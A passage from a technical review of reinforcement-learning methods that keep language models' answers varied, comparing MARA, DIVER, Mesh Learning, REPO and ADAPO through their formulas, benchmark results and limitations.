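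These methods do not transfer easily to a single policy, because users see its ordinary output and not just its best attempt. An archive of models avoids this problem. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolved small sets of additional weights for a language model and stored them in a grid according to their scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Over 30 runs, it covered a median of 82.5% of preference categories, compared with 70.0% for ORPO, a gradient-based method. Their scores on a general preference test were almost the same, at 75.5% and 75.0%. EvoPref produces many models, so part of its wider coverage may come from having more of them. Its grid also separates models by score, so two models with opposite opinions and equal scores would compete for one cell.

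A proof by Dang and colleagues, cited by Guo and colleagues, also limits the lesson from lexicase selection by showing that avoiding a single total is not always enough. On one benchmark function, algorithms that keep several objectives separate but don't measure crowding need exponential time, while standard algorithms that do measure it need only quadratic time.

### Rewarding variety among correct answers

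MARA, the method of GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the rewards so that the KL-penalized optimum includes all good answers equally. It takes a good answer that the starting model gives often, called the anchor, and raises the rewards of rarer good answers. For an answer y to be as likely as the anchor a at the optimum, its reward has to be

R(a) + β log[ π₀(a) / π₀(y) ]

In the earlier example, the formula gives the bonus of 0.23 that made algebra and the diagram equally likely. It adjusts the bonus when β or the starting probabilities change.

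The formula also shows how MARA acts during training. Subtracting the KL penalty's contribution, β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], from the new reward leaves

constant − β log π(y)

The starting probability of y cancels, and good answers get more credit the rarer they currently are. In effect, MARA is an entropy bonus that applies only to good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increases diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a molecule-design model. But MARA balances individual answers, as DPO does in theory, so a strategy with more correct wordings still ends up more common.

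*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVER, which adds a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of their group. One version compares the answers' wording, and another measures the share of an answer's formulas that no other answer in the group contains. An answer with five formulas, three of them unique, scores 0.6.

Hu and colleagues tried giving the bonus to correct answers, wrong answers or all answers. Only the bonus for correct answers worked. With the other two, answers became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. Penalizing length stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. This is probably because a wrong answer can easily be unusual. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, a bonus for all answers provides the only signal, and it favors the most unusual wrong answer.

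When only correct answers received the bonus, a seven-billion-parameter model's wording and formulas stayed varied, and its token entropy stayed moderate. With both kinds of bonus, it averaged 43.1% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a version of GRPO that allows larger increases in token probability and 41.8% for a method that controls entropy. Its pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 6.7 points higher than the entropy-control method's, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30. Varied formulas are better evidence of varied methods than varied wording is, but two solutions can use the same method with different formulas.

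DIVER's bonus changes which policies are best, although Hu and colleagues describe it as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policies unchanged. In their derivation, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the diversity of the finished answer. This diversity differs between answers, whereas both routes in the three-state example ended in a state with the same potential. DIVER therefore gives two correct answers different total rewards, so it can favor the rarer one.

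### Balancing whole strategies

Huang and colleagues attribute late drops in accuracy to the loss of strategies, and they designed Mesh Learning to preserve those strategies directly. Before training, a stronger language model writes four short suggestions for each problem, each naming a different method but giving no calculations. The model in training makes a separate group of attempts for each suggestion. A second component then compares how much the log-probability of each method's correct answers has risen since training began, and holds back the methods that have gained most.

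Suppose algebra has gained 2 and diagrams have gained nothing. A softmax turns these gains into shares of 88% and 12%, and the balancing term pushes algebra down and diagrams up until the shares are equal. If both had gained 2, the term would push neither. Mesh Learning is therefore designed to keep the starting ratio between methods, whereas IPS-GRPO and MARA are designed to make equally rewarded outcomes or answers equally common.

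Mesh Learning beat the strongest comparison method in all eight combinations of two models and four tests, by 1.6 to 13.4 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2026, where a four-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with the strongest comparison method. On the same test, Mesh Learning's pass@128 was 32.6 points higher than any other method's. The results have no error bars, and AIME has only 30 problems.

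GRPO scored 43.3% on AIME 2026 with or without the stronger model's suggestions, so the extra information in them cannot explain the gain by itself. Mesh Learning's separate groups resemble crowding, because attempts compete only with others that received the same suggestion. Unlike the lines of descent in crowding, which have separate genomes, the groups all update the same weights. Progress on one method can therefore still displace another, which may be why the balancing term is necessary.

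These results show better accuracy and a wider range of solved problems. They are weaker evidence that the models kept a variety of strategies, because neither pass@k nor Huang and colleagues' warning index measures how many different methods a model uses on one problem.

### Preserving token entropy

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, work at the level of tokens. REPO changes each token's advantage according to how likely the token was:

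new advantage = A − b [ log π(token) − mean log π ]

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%. With b = 0.1, the common token's advantage falls by 0.02 and the rare one's rises by 0.20. In the version Petrenko and colleagues tested, b is proportional to the size of the original advantage. Rare tokens get extra credit in good answers and a smaller penalty in bad ones. After each round of training, the trainer adjusts the strength of this correction to keep entropy near its starting value.

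ADAPO instead adjusts the upper clipping limit, which typically stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by a factor of 1.28. A token that starts with a probability above 78% can't reach this limit, so it mainly restrains less likely tokens. ADAPO raises the limit when entropy is too low and lowers it when entropy is too high.

Petrenko and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a test in which an agent completes tasks by operating apps through code. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. REPO and ADAPO kept entropy steady and scored higher than the methods they modify. After training on one of the two tasks, models trained with GRPO learned the other poorly, while those trained with REPO kept exploring and did better. The results are averages over three seeds.

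However, the best result did not require higher entropy. The top AppWorld scores, 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one, came from RLOO, a simpler algorithm with no entropy control. RLOO uses each batch of attempts for only one update, so it avoids some of the entropy loss that comes from reusing old attempts.

Petrenko and colleagues removed one cause of entropy loss, which is that training software often rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called BF16. They found that this rounding made updates hit the upper clipping limit more often and the lower one less often, which holds back unlikely tokens. When they stopped the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy under one algorithm rose instead of collapsing. The tasks and rewards were the same, so some reported cases of entropy collapse may be partly numerical artifacts.

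The study measures entropy and accuracy but not strategies, so the preserved variety may lie only in wording.

| Method | Where variety persisted | Accuracy or reward |
|---|---|---|
| IPS-GRPO | Outcomes, but not routes to them | More valid or high-reward solutions |
| DARS | Regions of similar outcomes | 34% less average reward in the navigation test |
| MARA | Good answers | No reported loss of quality |
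| DIVER | Wording and formulas of correct answers | Higher on average |
| Mesh Learning | Probably strategies, judging by pass@k | Higher on every test |
| REPO and ADAPO | Tokens | Higher than the methods they modify |

### What the remedies imply about causes

Low token entropy does not fully explain the loss of good alternatives. In the grid with two endpoints, an entropy bonus failed to preserve both, but correcting for how often each endpoint appeared succeeded. The TwoMax proofs show the same for populations, which still lose one of the solutions when every string is kept different.

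The successful corrections, which include fitness sharing, lexicase selection, IPS-GRPO and MARA, all stop a solution from gaining more total credit just because it is common. Their success fits the theory that softmax policy gradients favor whichever correct answer is already ahead, but does not prove it, because the same corrections would also reverse drift or offset a lopsided starting model. Two other changes would separate these explanations better. A KL penalty toward the policy just before each update should remove the advantage of common answers without pushing the policy back toward balance, and larger groups should reduce drift while leaving that advantage in place. If only one of these changes preserved both endpoints in the grid, that result would point to the main cause.

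The remedies are also evidence that a finer reward doesn't necessarily reduce diversity. MARA, DIVER and IPS-GRPO all give different rewards to answers that a pass-or-fail verifier would score equally, which increases reward resolution, and variety increases too. Their extra grades favor different answers than an ordinary quality score would. None of these experiments tests reward timing, because the task reward always arrives only at the end of an attempt.
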